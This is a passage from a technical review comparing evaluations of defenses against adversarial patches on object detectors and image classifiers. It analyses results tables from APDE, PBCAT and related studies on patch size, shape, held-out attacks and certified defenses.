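The two findings are compatible. Even a defense that blanks a large patch perfectly leaves a large area of the person hidden, and the larger patch may also be a stronger attack wherever the defense misses part of it. An occlusion control would separate these effects, but the study doesn't include one. APDE supplies the exact mask of every patch, so a tester could black out the true patch area and measure AP@0.5. The gap between that score and the defended score would show how much the defense loses by finding the patch imperfectly.

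How one averages also matters for small patches. Zheng and colleagues measure location accuracy by intersection over union, the same overlap that AP@0.5 uses for boxes, here applied to the true and predicted masks. They calculate it in two ways:

SmIoU = Σₙ TPₙ / Σₙ (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)

NmIoU = (1/N) Σₙ [TPₙ / (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)]

In image n, TP is the number of patch pixels that the defense masks, FP the number of background pixels it masks, and FN the number of patch pixels it misses. SmIoU pools the pixels of all images, so large patches dominate it, whereas NmIoU gives each image equal weight. Suppose a defense masks 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel patch in one image, misses a 100-pixel patch entirely in another, and masks no background pixels. SmIoU is then 89% and NmIoU is 45%, so reporting only SmIoU would hide the complete failure on the small patch.

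Zheng and colleagues suggest that a defense whose SmIoU is below its NmIoU often mistakes background for patch, as PAD does. NutNet is a counterexample. Its SmIoU is higher than its NmIoU, yet they also describe it as prone to masking background, and its performance loss on clean images also suggests this.

### One, two and three patches

The test on the number of patches uses T-SEA and two detectors. The scores are AP@0.5 for people, and FRCNN is Faster R-CNN.

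| Defense | YOLOv3, 1 | 2 | 3 | FRCNN, 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 | 43.67 | 41.04 | 36.52 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 | 86.12 | 83.57 | 81.42 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 81.31 | 84.74 | 81.31 | 80.94 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 | 85.92 | 84.14 | 81.35 |
| LGS | 78.37 | 74.81 | 72.63 | 74.23 | 71.48 | 67.28 |
| Adyolo | 71.08 | 67.42 | 63.84 | 73.07 | 69.34 | 65.70 |
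| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 57.33 | 67.35 | 65.62 | 61.39 |
| Jedi | 68.37 | 64.19 | 62.40 | 69.63 | 66.22 | 66.15 |
| Zmask | 77.45 | 75.41 | 71.28 | 69.25 | 64.36 | 62.19 |
| DIFFender | 69.41 | 67.23 | 68.02 | 68.34 | 66.22 | 65.73 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.50 | 68.32 | – | 70.63 | 70.04 | – |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.16 | 68.91 | – | 71.45 | 71.03 | – |

The empirical defenses lose between 1.4 and 7.4 points when the number of patches rises from one to three. The undefended detectors lose 5.1 and 7.2 points, so most of the decline may come from a stronger attack rather than from the defenses working less well. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether the patches stayed the same size or where they put the extra ones. If the size stayed the same, the covered area tripled.

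The two certified defenses lose less than a point going from one patch to two, but they start lower, and there are no results for three patches. Zheng and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. The table shows how well the two defenses did against these particular patches, not their guaranteed scores, which a later section covers.

This is the best-controlled comparison in the study because the attack method stays the same while the number of patches changes. Its main limitation is that NAPGuard was trained on the same attack, T-SEA, so when it did well with two and three patches, the number was new but the kind of pattern was familiar.

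### Five shapes, five attacks

Zheng and colleagues also compare the nine empirical defenses on patches of different shapes, again using AP@0.5 for people. The table's caption describes lower scores as better, but the text treats high scores as good, which is correct for a hiding attack because a higher AP means the detector still finds people well.

| Defense | Square (T-SEA) | Rectangle (AdvCloak) | Circle (AdvSticker) | Dog-shaped (UPC) | Cartoon (LAPs) |
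|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 81.94 | 64.14 | 83.12 | 82.83 | 83.42 |
| PAD | 79.85 | 59.04 | 78.58 | 84.19 | 85.28 |
| NAPGuard | 78.54 | 52.21 | 75.49 | 74.09 | 77.36 |
| LGS | 67.30 | 30.56 | 56.27 | 71.56 | 65.69 |
| Adyolo | 67.21 | 18.29 | 61.35 | 69.38 | 64.54 |
| SAC | 48.89 | 4.17 | 40.42 | 52.36 | 54.20 |
| Jedi | 62.98 | 35.24 | 69.24 | 67.24 | 64.37 |
| Zmask | 73.35 | 42.07 | 70.52 | 70.06 | 64.23 |
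| DIFFender | 57.35 | 27.40 | 62.74 | 67.28 | 61.02 |

Every defense does worst on the rectangle. A likely explanation is that each shape comes from a different attack method and AdvCloak, which produces the rectangle, is the most harmful of the five. The shape itself is a less likely cause, particularly for NAPGuard, which marks patches with rectangular boxes. The undefended scores would help to check whether AdvCloak is the most harmful, but the table omits them.

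The attacks differ in other ways too. For AdvSticker, Zheng and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' sticker with "person" as the target. That target suits an appearing attack better than a hiding one, so the circular patch may also have had a different goal. The cartoon attack, LAPs, isn't among the 13 attacks in the dataset.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles, and they attribute this to its rectangular boxes and rectangular training patches. Their explanation is plausible, but the scores give it little support. On the circle, dog and cartoon, NAPGuard scores one to five points lower than on the square but more than 20 points higher than on the rectangle. To isolate the effect of shape, a tester would need to run one attack method on masks of equal area and optimize a new pattern for each outline.

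The table does support the more cautious finding that NutNet and PAD do fairly well on all five patches. Neither defense trains on adversarial patches.

### Natural-looking patches and a different goal

The defenses improve AP much less against the dog patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, than against other attacks. SAC raises AP@0.5 by 12.22 points under T-SEA, by 0.19 under DM-NAP and not at all under GNAP. Part of the reason is that the dog patches do less damage, which leaves less to recover. Without a defense, AP@0.5 is 73.48 under GNAP and 36.57 under T-SEA. PAD adds only 9.67 points under GNAP and 36.98 under T-SEA, but the resulting AP@0.5 is still higher under GNAP (83.15) than under T-SEA (73.55). Ranking the attacks by improvement alone would therefore make GNAP look more dangerous than T-SEA, even though it is the weaker attack.

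Some of the failure is real, since SAC recovers none of the loss caused by GNAP. Wu and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches are difficult because their fine detail resembles the surroundings more closely. Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail but found little difference between the two kinds of patch. They suspect that natural-looking patches differ too much from the patches used to train the defenses.

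As evidence they use the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises as two sets of images differ more in the features that a neural network extracts from them. Among patches made for DDETR, those from T-SEA, TC-EGA and AdvPatch are 61 to 97 units from each other and 107 to 137 from the two dog attacks. Among patches made for YOLOv2, the TC-EGA patch is an outlier, 142 units from the AdvPatch patch and 163 from the T-SEA patch. NAPGuard also has its lowest YOLOv2 score on the TC-EGA patch, 47.48, compared with 72.87 on T-SEA. This fits their account, though the evidence comes from a handful of patches.

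The appearing attack differs from the others in its goal as well as its pattern. It tries to make a detector report people who are not there, so a lower AP is better. Zheng and colleagues made one such patch for YOLOv2 and tested it on six detectors. PAD and NutNet reduced AP to zero on all six. Adyolo left AP almost unchanged on YOLOv2 (35.13, compared with 35.43 without a defense) and slightly higher on the other five, apparently because Adyolo detected the patch as a person. Without a defense, the patch barely fooled several of the detectors (AP was 1.78 on Mask R-CNN and 2.99 on SSD), so the results on them are weak evidence about any defense.

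### Retraining with AdvCloak and AdvTshirt held out

Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on APDE without any AdvCloak or AdvTshirt patches, then tested them on both kinds of patch. They repeated this with APRICOT, the dataset of photographed patches, and with GAP. The table gives AP@0.5 for people. A dash marks a combination without a result. The original NAPGuard had already been trained on GAP.

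| Held-out attack | Defense | Original | APRICOT | GAP | APDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak | SAC | 4.17 | – | 63.19 | 71.29 |
| AdvCloak | Adyolo | 18.29 | 14.43 | 21.04 | 22.36 |
| AdvCloak | NAPGuard | 52.21 | 43.85 | – | 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | SAC | 34.27 | – | 45.06 | 64.47 |
| AdvTshirt | Adyolo | 8.19 | 17.31 | 29.83 | 37.53 |
| AdvTshirt | NAPGuard | 50.21 | 41.27 | – | 70.89 |

The new training data raised SAC's score from 4.17 to 71.29 but Adyolo's only from 18.29 to 22.36 on the same attack, so varied training patches don't help every defense equally. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

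The APDE paper attributes the improvements to the variety of patches in APDE, but APDE is also about ten times as large as GAP, and the experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity. For SAC, GAP alone accounts for 59 of the 67 points gained on AdvCloak. Training on APRICOT made NAPGuard worse on both attacks, which shows that retraining can also weaken a defense against unseen patches.

The headline improvement of 15.09 points is the mean of 21 gains, 15 on five attacks that were in the training data and six on held-out attacks. The mean gain is 9.6 points on the training attacks and 28.7 points on the held-out attacks. The held-out gain is larger because the scores started lower. SAC's result on AdvCloak also raises it, and without that result the mean held-out gain would be 21.0 points.

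The final scores are more informative than the gains. After retraining, NAPGuard scored 85.10 to 86.31 on the five familiar attacks, but 73.16 and 70.89 on the two held-out ones. Adyolo's drop was much larger, from at least 70.91 on every familiar attack to 22.36 and 37.53 on the held-out ones. Testing on APDE's standard split would not have shown most of these drops.

These attacks are truly held out, but APDE has only three patches from AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, all made for YOLOv2 or YOLOv3. Zheng and colleagues didn't re-optimize them against the retrained defenses. They also didn't hold out any patch size or number of patches, so the experiment tests new attack methods but can't show whether retraining helps with larger patches.

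### Finding the patch and protecting the person

Some developers evaluate a defense only by how accurately it locates patches. Zheng and colleagues found that defenses that locate patches more accurately don't necessarily preserve person detection better. The table compares patch localization (SmIoU) with person detection (AP@0.5) under two attacks.

| Defense | T-SEA, SmIoU (%) | T-SEA, person AP (%) | TC-EGA, SmIoU (%) | TC-EGA, person AP (%) |
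|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 77.18 | 79.21 | 49.23 | 68.20 |
| PAD | 23.88 | 73.55 | 21.38 | 72.78 |
| Adyolo | 22.39 | 56.30 | 35.90 | 64.32 |
| SAC | 21.22 | 48.79 | 31.84 | 58.75 |
| NutNet | 18.05 | 68.03 | 43.79 | 80.16 |
| DIFFender | 8.40 | 47.58 | 11.87 | 59.98 |

The rankings for locating patches and for protecting people mostly agree under T-SEA, where only NutNet is out of place. Under TC-EGA the rankings diverge: NAPGuard locates patches best but comes third in protection, while PAD is second-worst at locating them and second-best at protecting people.

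The measures diverge because they penalize different mistakes. A defense that masks a stretch of wall along with the patch gets a low SmIoU, but the detector can still find the person. Masking the person's head might cover fewer pixels but harm detection more. Location accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the patch must be masked to stop it from working.

GAP provides a similar example, but Wu and colleagues score the patch finder by patch AP@0.5, which treats the patches as the objects to detect. According to the supplement to *NAPGuard*, the defense scored 99.04 on one natural-looking patch, DM-NAP-Anime, and 86.87 on another, LAP-Flower. After the defense blanked the patches, YOLOv5's AP for people was 71.12 with the first and 84.29 with the second. Both results were about ten points higher than with no defense, so the higher patch AP brought no extra protection.

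Zheng and colleagues instead recommend AP for the attacked object, because it agrees closely with "defense performance". They measure that performance by ASR, which also depends on whether the detector finds the person, so AP and ASR should agree to some extent. The recommendation is still sound, because the detector's purpose is to find people.

Zheng and colleagues tested the defenses on 540 frames of 30 printed patches, taken at distances of 3, 6 and 9 meters, at five light levels and from many angles. PAD, near the top in the digital tests, fell behind many other defenses because it often mistook people for patches and masked them. The attacks weakened with distance, with AP rising from about 60% to 85%, and the defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead. As in APRICOT's photographs, distance changes more than a patch's apparent size, so this isn't a clean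 test of size. There were also only 18 frames per patch on average, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle for every patch.

### Adaptive attacks

For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues reused adaptive attacks that each defense's developers had published. They designed new attacks for the other four. Against Adyolo and NAPGuard, they added the patch finder's output to the attack's loss to favor patches the defense doesn't detect. Against LGS, they favored smooth patches. They couldn't calculate gradients through PAD's large segmentation model, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings.

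Results vary widely across the defenses. The attack bypasses SAC easily, and smooth patches get past LGS. DIFFender is more robust than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in DIFFender's diffusion model. Zmask and Jedi are also relatively robust, because a patch that avoids strong internal responses or high entropy is much less effective.

Adaptive attacks leave PAD largely unaffected, but Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of optimizing through the segmentation model. An attacker who found a way around that might do much better. Zmask and Jedi are "relatively robust" in the sense that an adaptive attack adds little to the damage, but both were already among the four weakest defenses against ordinary patches.

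Zheng and colleagues don't break the adaptive results down by patch size, shape or number, so APDE's published results would not show if a defense failed only against patches that are both enlarged and adaptive, as Feature Norm Clipping did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

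## Tests on kinds of attack left out of training

Zheng and colleagues held out two methods of making a patch, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, when they retrained defenses. Other researchers hold out a whole kind of attack, for example by training on rectangles and testing on eyeglass frames or patterned clothing. A good score on such a test is better evidence that a defense will work on unseen attacks than a good score on familiar patches, but a poor score is harder to interpret because the new attack usually differs from the training patches in several ways at once.

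### Training on rectangles

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) first tested two defenses built for small changes across the whole image. These were adversarial training on such changes and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. Neither worked well against adversarial eyeglass frames on faces. Under strong attacks, the best adversarially trained classifier was right on fewer than 40% of the photographs, and smoothing on fewer than 20%.

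They then trained classifiers on adversarial rectangles. For each training image, the attack slides a gray rectangle across the picture, in steps of five pixels on faces and two on traffic signs, to find the position where the classifier's loss is highest. It then optimizes the pattern inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version uses gradients to shortlist 30 positions on a face, or 10 on a sign, and tries the gray rectangle only at those.

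Each classifier saw a single rectangle size in training. On the 224×224 face images the rectangle was 100×50 or 70×70 pixels, about 10% of the image. On the 32×32 sign images it was 10×5 or 7×7 pixels, about 5%. Wu and colleagues tested the classifiers on three attacks that they had not used in training:

| Attack | Area of image | Shape | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rectangle | 10% (faces), 5% (signs) | rectangle or square | searched for each image | one |
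| Eyeglass frames | 6.5% | frame outline | around the eyes | one |
| Stop-sign stickers | not stated | small rectangles | fixed places on the sign | several |
| Universal patch | 5% to 25% | square, rotated | random | one |

The eyeglass test changes the shape most. The frames cover about two thirds of the area of the training rectangle, which makes their size fairly easy to defend against. Their position isn't really new either, because the rectangle lands on the upper lip and the eyes in the published examples of the training attack. The paper's curves show that the rectangle-trained classifiers did far better than the two older defenses against attacks of up to 300 steps. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), who include two of the three original researchers, put the improvement at 80% in *FACESEC*.

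### Stickers on 40 stop signs

In the sticker test, the attacker fills a fixed set of small rectangles instead of a single one. Wu and colleagues ran it on 40 stop signs. The table shows accuracy on clean signs of all kinds, then on the attacked stop signs. Each of the five classifiers labelled at least 97.5% of the stop signs correctly when they had no stickers.

| Classifier | Clean signs (%) | 10 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) | 1,000 steps (%) |
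|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.7 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
| Adversarial training, whole image | 97.0 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| 7×7 squares, full search | 92.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| 7×7 squares, shortlist | 95.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |

The 90.5% is the best of 16 results in the appendix, which cover two rectangle shapes, two search methods and four numbers of training steps. The other 15 range from 71% to 88.5%, and all 16 average 81.5%. Wu and colleagues say they chose the best parameters for each defense. They seem to have chosen them using the sticker attack itself, in which case the attack was left out of training but used for tuning. The main finding still holds, because even the worst of the 16 classifiers beats randomized smoothing by 8.5 points. But 81.5% is a better estimate than 90.5% of what a developer would get without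 knowing the test attack.

With only 40 signs, the sampling error is also about five percentage points at these accuracies. Every attacked image is a stop sign, so a classifier biased toward predicting "stop" would look robust. The best classifier was less accurate than the undefended one on clean signs (92.5% compared with 98.7%), which is consistent with a slight bias of this kind but could have other causes.

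### Universal patches from 5% to 25% of the image

In the third test, Wu and colleagues varied the size of a square universal patch, so only this test measures extrapolation in size. They optimized the patches on 27 face images to produce a chosen label and placed them at random positions and angles. The table gives accuracy on faces by the share of the image the patch covers.

| Classifier | None | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
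|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| 100×50, full search | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| 100×50, shortlist | 99.5 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 24.6 |
| 70×70, full search | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| 70×70, shortlist | 98.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 31.3 |

All four rectangle-trained classifiers lose at most three points at patch areas up to 10%, the area used in training. They still do well at 15%, but range from 57.5% to 92.2% at 20%, and all fall below 45% at 25%. The protection holds when the patch's edge length grows from 70 to 87 pixels, but is mostly gone at 112 pixels, 1.6 times the training size. Feature Norm Clipping stopped helping a person detector at a similar factor of 1.5.

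The paper's main text describes the defense as highly robust even when the patch covers 20% of the image, which is fair for one or two of the four classifiers. Testing patches only up to 15% would have missed the collapse, and jumping from 10% to 25% would have placed it much too early.

On traffic signs, accuracy falls gradually as the patch grows. The best classifier, trained on 7×7 squares, scores 90.7% when the patch covers 5% of the image, 81.8% at 15% and 58.7% at 25%. The undefended classifier scores 22.5% at 25%. That patch has five times the training area, compared with two and a half times in the face test, yet the sign classifier keeps more of its accuracy than the face classifier does. So the largest patch a defense can handle isn't a fixed multiple of the patch size it was trained on.

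None of these tests includes an occlusion control, such as a plain gray square of the same size. A square covering a quarter of a face photograph can hide both eyes, so occlusion alone might cause many of the errors at 25%. The patches are also universal and targeted, which usually makes them weaker than image-specific, untargeted patches.

Wu and colleagues tried three more shapes: a set of triangles with a circle, one large triangle, and a heart. They report that the defense transferred to all three. The heart covers 8% of the face, again less than the training rectangle, so these results support transfer to new shapes of familiar or smaller size.

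When the attacker could instead change every pixel in the image by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, the rectangle-trained face classifiers were right on 0.4% to 3.4% of images, compared with 1.7% for the undefended one. Wu and colleagues call the defense largely unhelpful against such changes, but on traffic signs it raised accuracy from 61.6% to between 76.6% and 79.5%.

### The same defense on five face-recognition systems

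The eyeglass result came from one network. Tong and colleagues applied rectangle training to five networks: VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace. They tested each on 100 photographs, one per person, with three attacks. The attacks were the eyeglass frame, stickers on the forehead and both cheeks that covered about 20% of the image in total, and a grid of colored blocks printed on a face mask. Before the rectangle training, each attack succeeded on at least 94% of the photographs for every network.

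After the training, the mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five models. VGGFace was right on more than 70% of photographs with eyeglass frames or stickers, but was very vulnerable to masks. The training cut FaceNet's failure rate with masks from 100% to 24%, but helped it much less against eyeglass frames and stickers.

The stickers have twice the area of the original training rectangle and come in three pieces, so neither a larger area nor more pieces was enough to defeat the defense on VGGFace. It is unclear why the masks defeated it. The attacker's freedom in choosing the pattern can't be the reason, because the mask's 16×8 blocks have only 384 adjustable color values, compared with 14,700 in a 70×70 rectangle. Two possible explanations are that the mask hides the nose and mouth, and that its coarse blocks look unlike the fine patterns in training. Testing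 a plain mask of the same shape would help to separate them, but Tong and colleagues don't report such a test. FaceNet's result shows that masks aren't the harder attack for every network.

### PBCAT: small patches in training, clothing in testing

*PBCAT* describes a similar test for object detectors, with a larger difference between the training and test attacks. The researchers trained the detectors on small patches and tested them on clothes covered in an adversarial pattern.

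1. Give each object a 50% chance of carrying a patch, centered at a random point near the middle of its bounding box.
2. Make the patch a square with an edge of λd, where d is the diagonal of the box and λ = √2/5, or about 0.28.
3. Divide the square into 64 smaller squares and keep the 32 where the detector's loss is most sensitive to the pixel values.
4. Change the pixels in those 32 squares by up to 64/255, a quarter of the full range, and every pixel in the image by up to 4/255, which is too faint to see.

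The area of the patch that remains is

½ (λd)² = ½ × (2/25) d² = 0.04 d²,

or 8% of a square box. One of the three test attacks, AdvPatch, puts a square patch on each person. Under the baseline rule that Zhang and colleagues attribute to it, the edge is 0.2d and the area is (0.2d)² = 0.04 d², exactly the same. The AdvPatch test therefore has a new outline and stronger colors, but the area is familiar.

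The other two attacks differ greatly from the training patches. AdvTexture tiles a pattern over a whole outfit, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage. The researchers rendered a person in these clothes onto 130 background photographs. They optimized all three attacks against each defended detector. The table gives AP@0.5 for detecting people with Faster R-CNN.

| Defense | AdvPatch (%) | AdvTexture (%) | AdvCaT (%) |
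|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Segment and Complete | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Feature Norm Clipping | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| MTD (faint noise) | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD (faint noise) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| *PBCAT* | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The 29.7-point gain in the abstract is the difference between 60.2 and 30.5 on AdvTexture. The baseline is AdvOD, a detector that its developers adversarially trained on faint whole-image changes, with no patches at all. Against AdvCaT the gain over AdvOD is 16.8 points. Against AdvPatch the best rival is Jedi, and the gain is 13.2 points. (The text names Segment and Complete as the best defense without adversarial training, but Jedi scores higher in the paper's own table.)

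Without an attack, the undefended detector scores 86.4% on the rendered scenes. Almost all the defenses built for patches fail completely against adversarial clothing, while AdvOD, which wasn't designed for physical attacks, keeps a third or more of its accuracy. Occlusion can't explain the failures, because printed clothes hide no more of a person than plain ones do.

### Which part of the training helps

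The researchers retrained the detector with parts of the method removed. They didn't train a version with faint noise alone, but AdvOD is close to one because *PBCAT* follows its training recipe.

| Training | AdvPatch (%) | AdvTexture (%) | AdvCaT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Whole square patch only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole square patch and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
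| Random half of the patch and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Most sensitive half and noise | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave no protection, even against patches. Adding the faint noise helped against all three attacks. But training on whole patches plus noise did better than noise alone against AdvPatch and worse against both kinds of clothing. A developer who tested only on patches would have counted the whole patches as an improvement and missed the weaker protection against clothing.

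Choosing which half of the patch to keep made the largest difference on clothing, and the effect differed between the two kinds of clothing. On AdvCaT, keeping a random half instead of the whole patch raised the score by 27.5 points, and choosing the most sensitive half added another 9.4. On AdvTexture, a random half lowered the score by 10.7 points and the most sensitive half raised it by 49.1. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both attacks are adversarial clothing, were absent from training and were tested on the same rendered scenes, yet success on one is a poor guide to success on the other.

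Larger training patches didn't help against larger attacks. With 16 squares per patch, increasing the patch's edge length by half lowered the AdvTexture score from 50.8% to 49.1%, and doubling the edge length lowered it to 24.6%. The researchers suspect that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from, so they cover the rest of the image with faint noise instead.

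They compared all these settings on the three attacks used in the main test. So the clothing, like the stop signs, was left out of training but apparently used in tuning. Keeping 70% of the squares instead of 50% gives 19.0% on AdvTexture, and treating every pixel as its own square gives 20.4%. A developer who had to choose these settings without seeing any adversarial clothes could easily have scored below AdvOD. The full method scores 60.2% on AdvTexture in some of the paper's tables and 63.3% in others, so differences of three points mean little.

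The results also depend on the detector. For two others, the researchers trained with smaller and fainter patches:

| Detector | Defense | AdvPatch (%) | AdvTexture (%) | AdvCaT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | None | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | *PBCAT* | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | None | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | *PBCAT* | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

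On FCOS, the defense transfers well to AdvTexture and poorly to AdvCaT, and on DN-DETR the reverse is true. The paper emphasizes the defense's 28.1-point gain over AdvOD on FCOS against AdvPatch. But AdvOD made FCOS perform worse than it did with no defense, and the gain over no defense is 4.1 points.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) avoid training on patches altogether in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, a follow-up from much the same group. Their filter splits an image into detail at several scales and blurs any region where the detail is unusually strong at one of them. An adversarially trained detector then processes the filtered image. They report an AP@0.5 more than 21 points above earlier defenses under attacks designed against the filter. However, they designed the defense by comparing AdvPatch and AdvTexture patterns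 with ordinary image regions, so a test on either attack is not fully held out, even though no model trained on it.

### Seen patches, unseen patches and unseen photographs

Studies of patch detection, where a model only has to decide whether an image carries a patch, change much less between training and testing. Ojaswee and Agarwal, in *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection*, pasted the ten ImageNet-Patch patterns onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. That gave 40,000 patched images and 4,000 clean ones. They defined three protocols:

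- Seen patch: train and test on the same pattern.
- Unseen patch: train on one pattern and test on others.
- Unseen dataset: train on ImageNet photographs and test on COCO photographs.

They trained four networks on one pattern at a time. Their main table averages each network's accuracy over all the patterns, including the one used in training, so it mixes seen and unseen results. Averaged over the ten training patterns, the ImageNet scores are 78.2% for Xception, 75.2% for VGG16, 70.8% for MobileNet and 70.6% for NASMobileNet. If a network did better on its training pattern than on the others, its average on unseen patterns must be lower than these figures. For instance, if VGG16 scored 98% on its training pattern, its average on the other nine would be 72.7%.

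NASMobileNet's accuracy fell by only 3% on new patterns, the smallest drop among the four networks. But its accuracy on seen patterns was already at least 17.4% below that of the other networks, which left less room for a drop. Its small gap between seen and unseen scores is therefore not a merit, because both scores are low.

Moving to COCO photographs lowered Xception's score by 6.6 points on average, VGG16's by 1.5 and MobileNet's by 0.6. These drops are smaller than the paper's description of the drop as significant might suggest.

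Kumar and Agarwal built on this dataset in April 2026 and separated the protocols more clearly. They split the images 60:40, giving 1,200 training and 800 test images for the clean class and for each pattern. In the unseen-patch test, they trained on each of the ten patterns in turn. They added three kinds of natural noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) to the test images only.

The headline scores are 99.3% for seen patterns on COCO and 79.9% for unseen ones, but these come from different models. VGG16 features with an AdaBoost classifier did best on seen patterns, and features from a vision transformer (ViT) with a linear classifier did best on unseen ones. The table uses the linear classifier throughout so that the scores are comparable. The figures are averages over the ten training patterns, and some of these averages were calculated for this report from the results for each pattern.

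| Features | Photographs | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Seen, noisy (%) | Unseen, noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | COCO | 97.8 | 71.2 | 95.9 | – |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 97.9 | 69.3 | 94.9 | – |
| ViT | COCO | 96.8 | 79.9 | – | 73.7 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 96.5 | 76.9 | – | 71.3 |

Scores fall by 17 to 29 points with a new pattern and by two to six points with noise. If clean and patched images are equally common, guessing would score 50%, so VGG16 loses more than half of its advantage over guessing when the pattern changes. VGG16 scores slightly higher than the other model on seen patterns but much lower on unseen ones, so a developer who chose between them using the seen protocol would pick the one that handles new patterns worse.

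With ViT features on COCO, accuracy on unseen patterns ranges from 73% to 86%, depending on which pattern the developer trains on. In a later experiment on data augmentation, Kumar and Agarwal use the best-performing training pattern and report 85%, but a developer would learn which pattern is best only after testing on the unseen ones. Adding random noise to the training images lowered accuracy from 85% to 79.8%, so more varied training data doesn't always improve accuracy on new patterns.

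In their tests of ordinary classifiers, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 60.9% with patches alone to 19.7% with patches and Gaussian noise. There is no result for noise alone, so the patch may have had little to do with the further drop. The targeted success rate is better evidence, because noise alone would rarely produce the one label a patch aims for. It rose from 7.0% to 27.7% on ResNet-50, which suggests that noise makes these patches more effective.

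### What a failure on a new kind of attack can mean

A successful test on a held-out attack shows that the defense can handle that attack's combination of mask and pattern, but not that it can handle each change separately. Eyeglass frames combine an unfamiliar shape with a smaller area, and the smaller area may have offset the difficulty of the shape. Frames covering 15% of the face could give a different result.

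A detector's robustness to one attack is also weak evidence of its robustness to others in the same category. AdvOD kept an AP@0.5 of 30.5% against AdvTexture and 39.6% against AdvCaT. What appears to be the same detector fell to 5.97% against the clothes of Zhang and colleagues, who set the texture pixel by pixel and dropped the requirement that it look natural. *PBCAT* has no result for such clothes, so it would be risky to treat its 60.2% against AdvTexture as evidence of robustness to adversarial clothing in general.

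A test that changes several properties at once can't show a developer what to fix when a defense fails. In the *PBCAT* experiments, more training on larger patches gave worse results, though it would be the obvious fix if area were the cause.

The size experiment with Feature Norm Clipping was more controlled. Zhang and colleagues kept the attack method, the square shape and the placement rule the same. They also optimized every patch at 300×300 pixels and then scaled it to the required size, so the attacker had the same number of values to choose at each size. When the protection vanished at 1.5 times the baseline, the larger area on the person was the only remaining explanation. The unseen-patch protocol similarly isolates the effect of pattern. It can't detect a weakness to larger patches, though, and the clothing tests can't identify patch size as the cause of a failure, so a developer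 needs both kinds of test. The split proposed later in this report combines them.

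## Certified defenses and the patch sizes they assume

In a certified test, the tester declares a set of allowed masks, such as one 32×32 square at any position. The certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof rules out a wrong answer, whatever the attacker puts inside any of those masks. This involves no attack, unlike the tests described so far, in which the tester tries some patches and counts the successes.

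Let D be the declared set, and let cᵢ(m, δ) be the earlier cᵢ(m) for the defended classifier and a given pattern δ. Then

certified accuracy ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ [minimum of cᵢ(m, δ) over all m in D and all δ] ≤ accuracy under any attack within D.

The middle term is R_worst from the first section, with the minimum taken over patterns as well as masks. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and a certificate gives a lower bound that covers every position. But the proof holds only for the sizes, shapes and numbers of patches in D.

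### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier. It blanks a square of the image, classifies what remains, and repeats this with the square in other places. The paper's term for these squares is "masks", but "covers" is clearer because the patch has its own mask. By default there are 36 covers in a 6×6 grid, and at least one must hide the whole patch wherever the patch is.

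1. Classify the image under each cover. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each cover that gave a minority label and add every cover in turn as a second one. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

To certify an image, the tester checks that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of covers, including each cover paired with itself. With 36 covers, this takes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 runs of the classifier.

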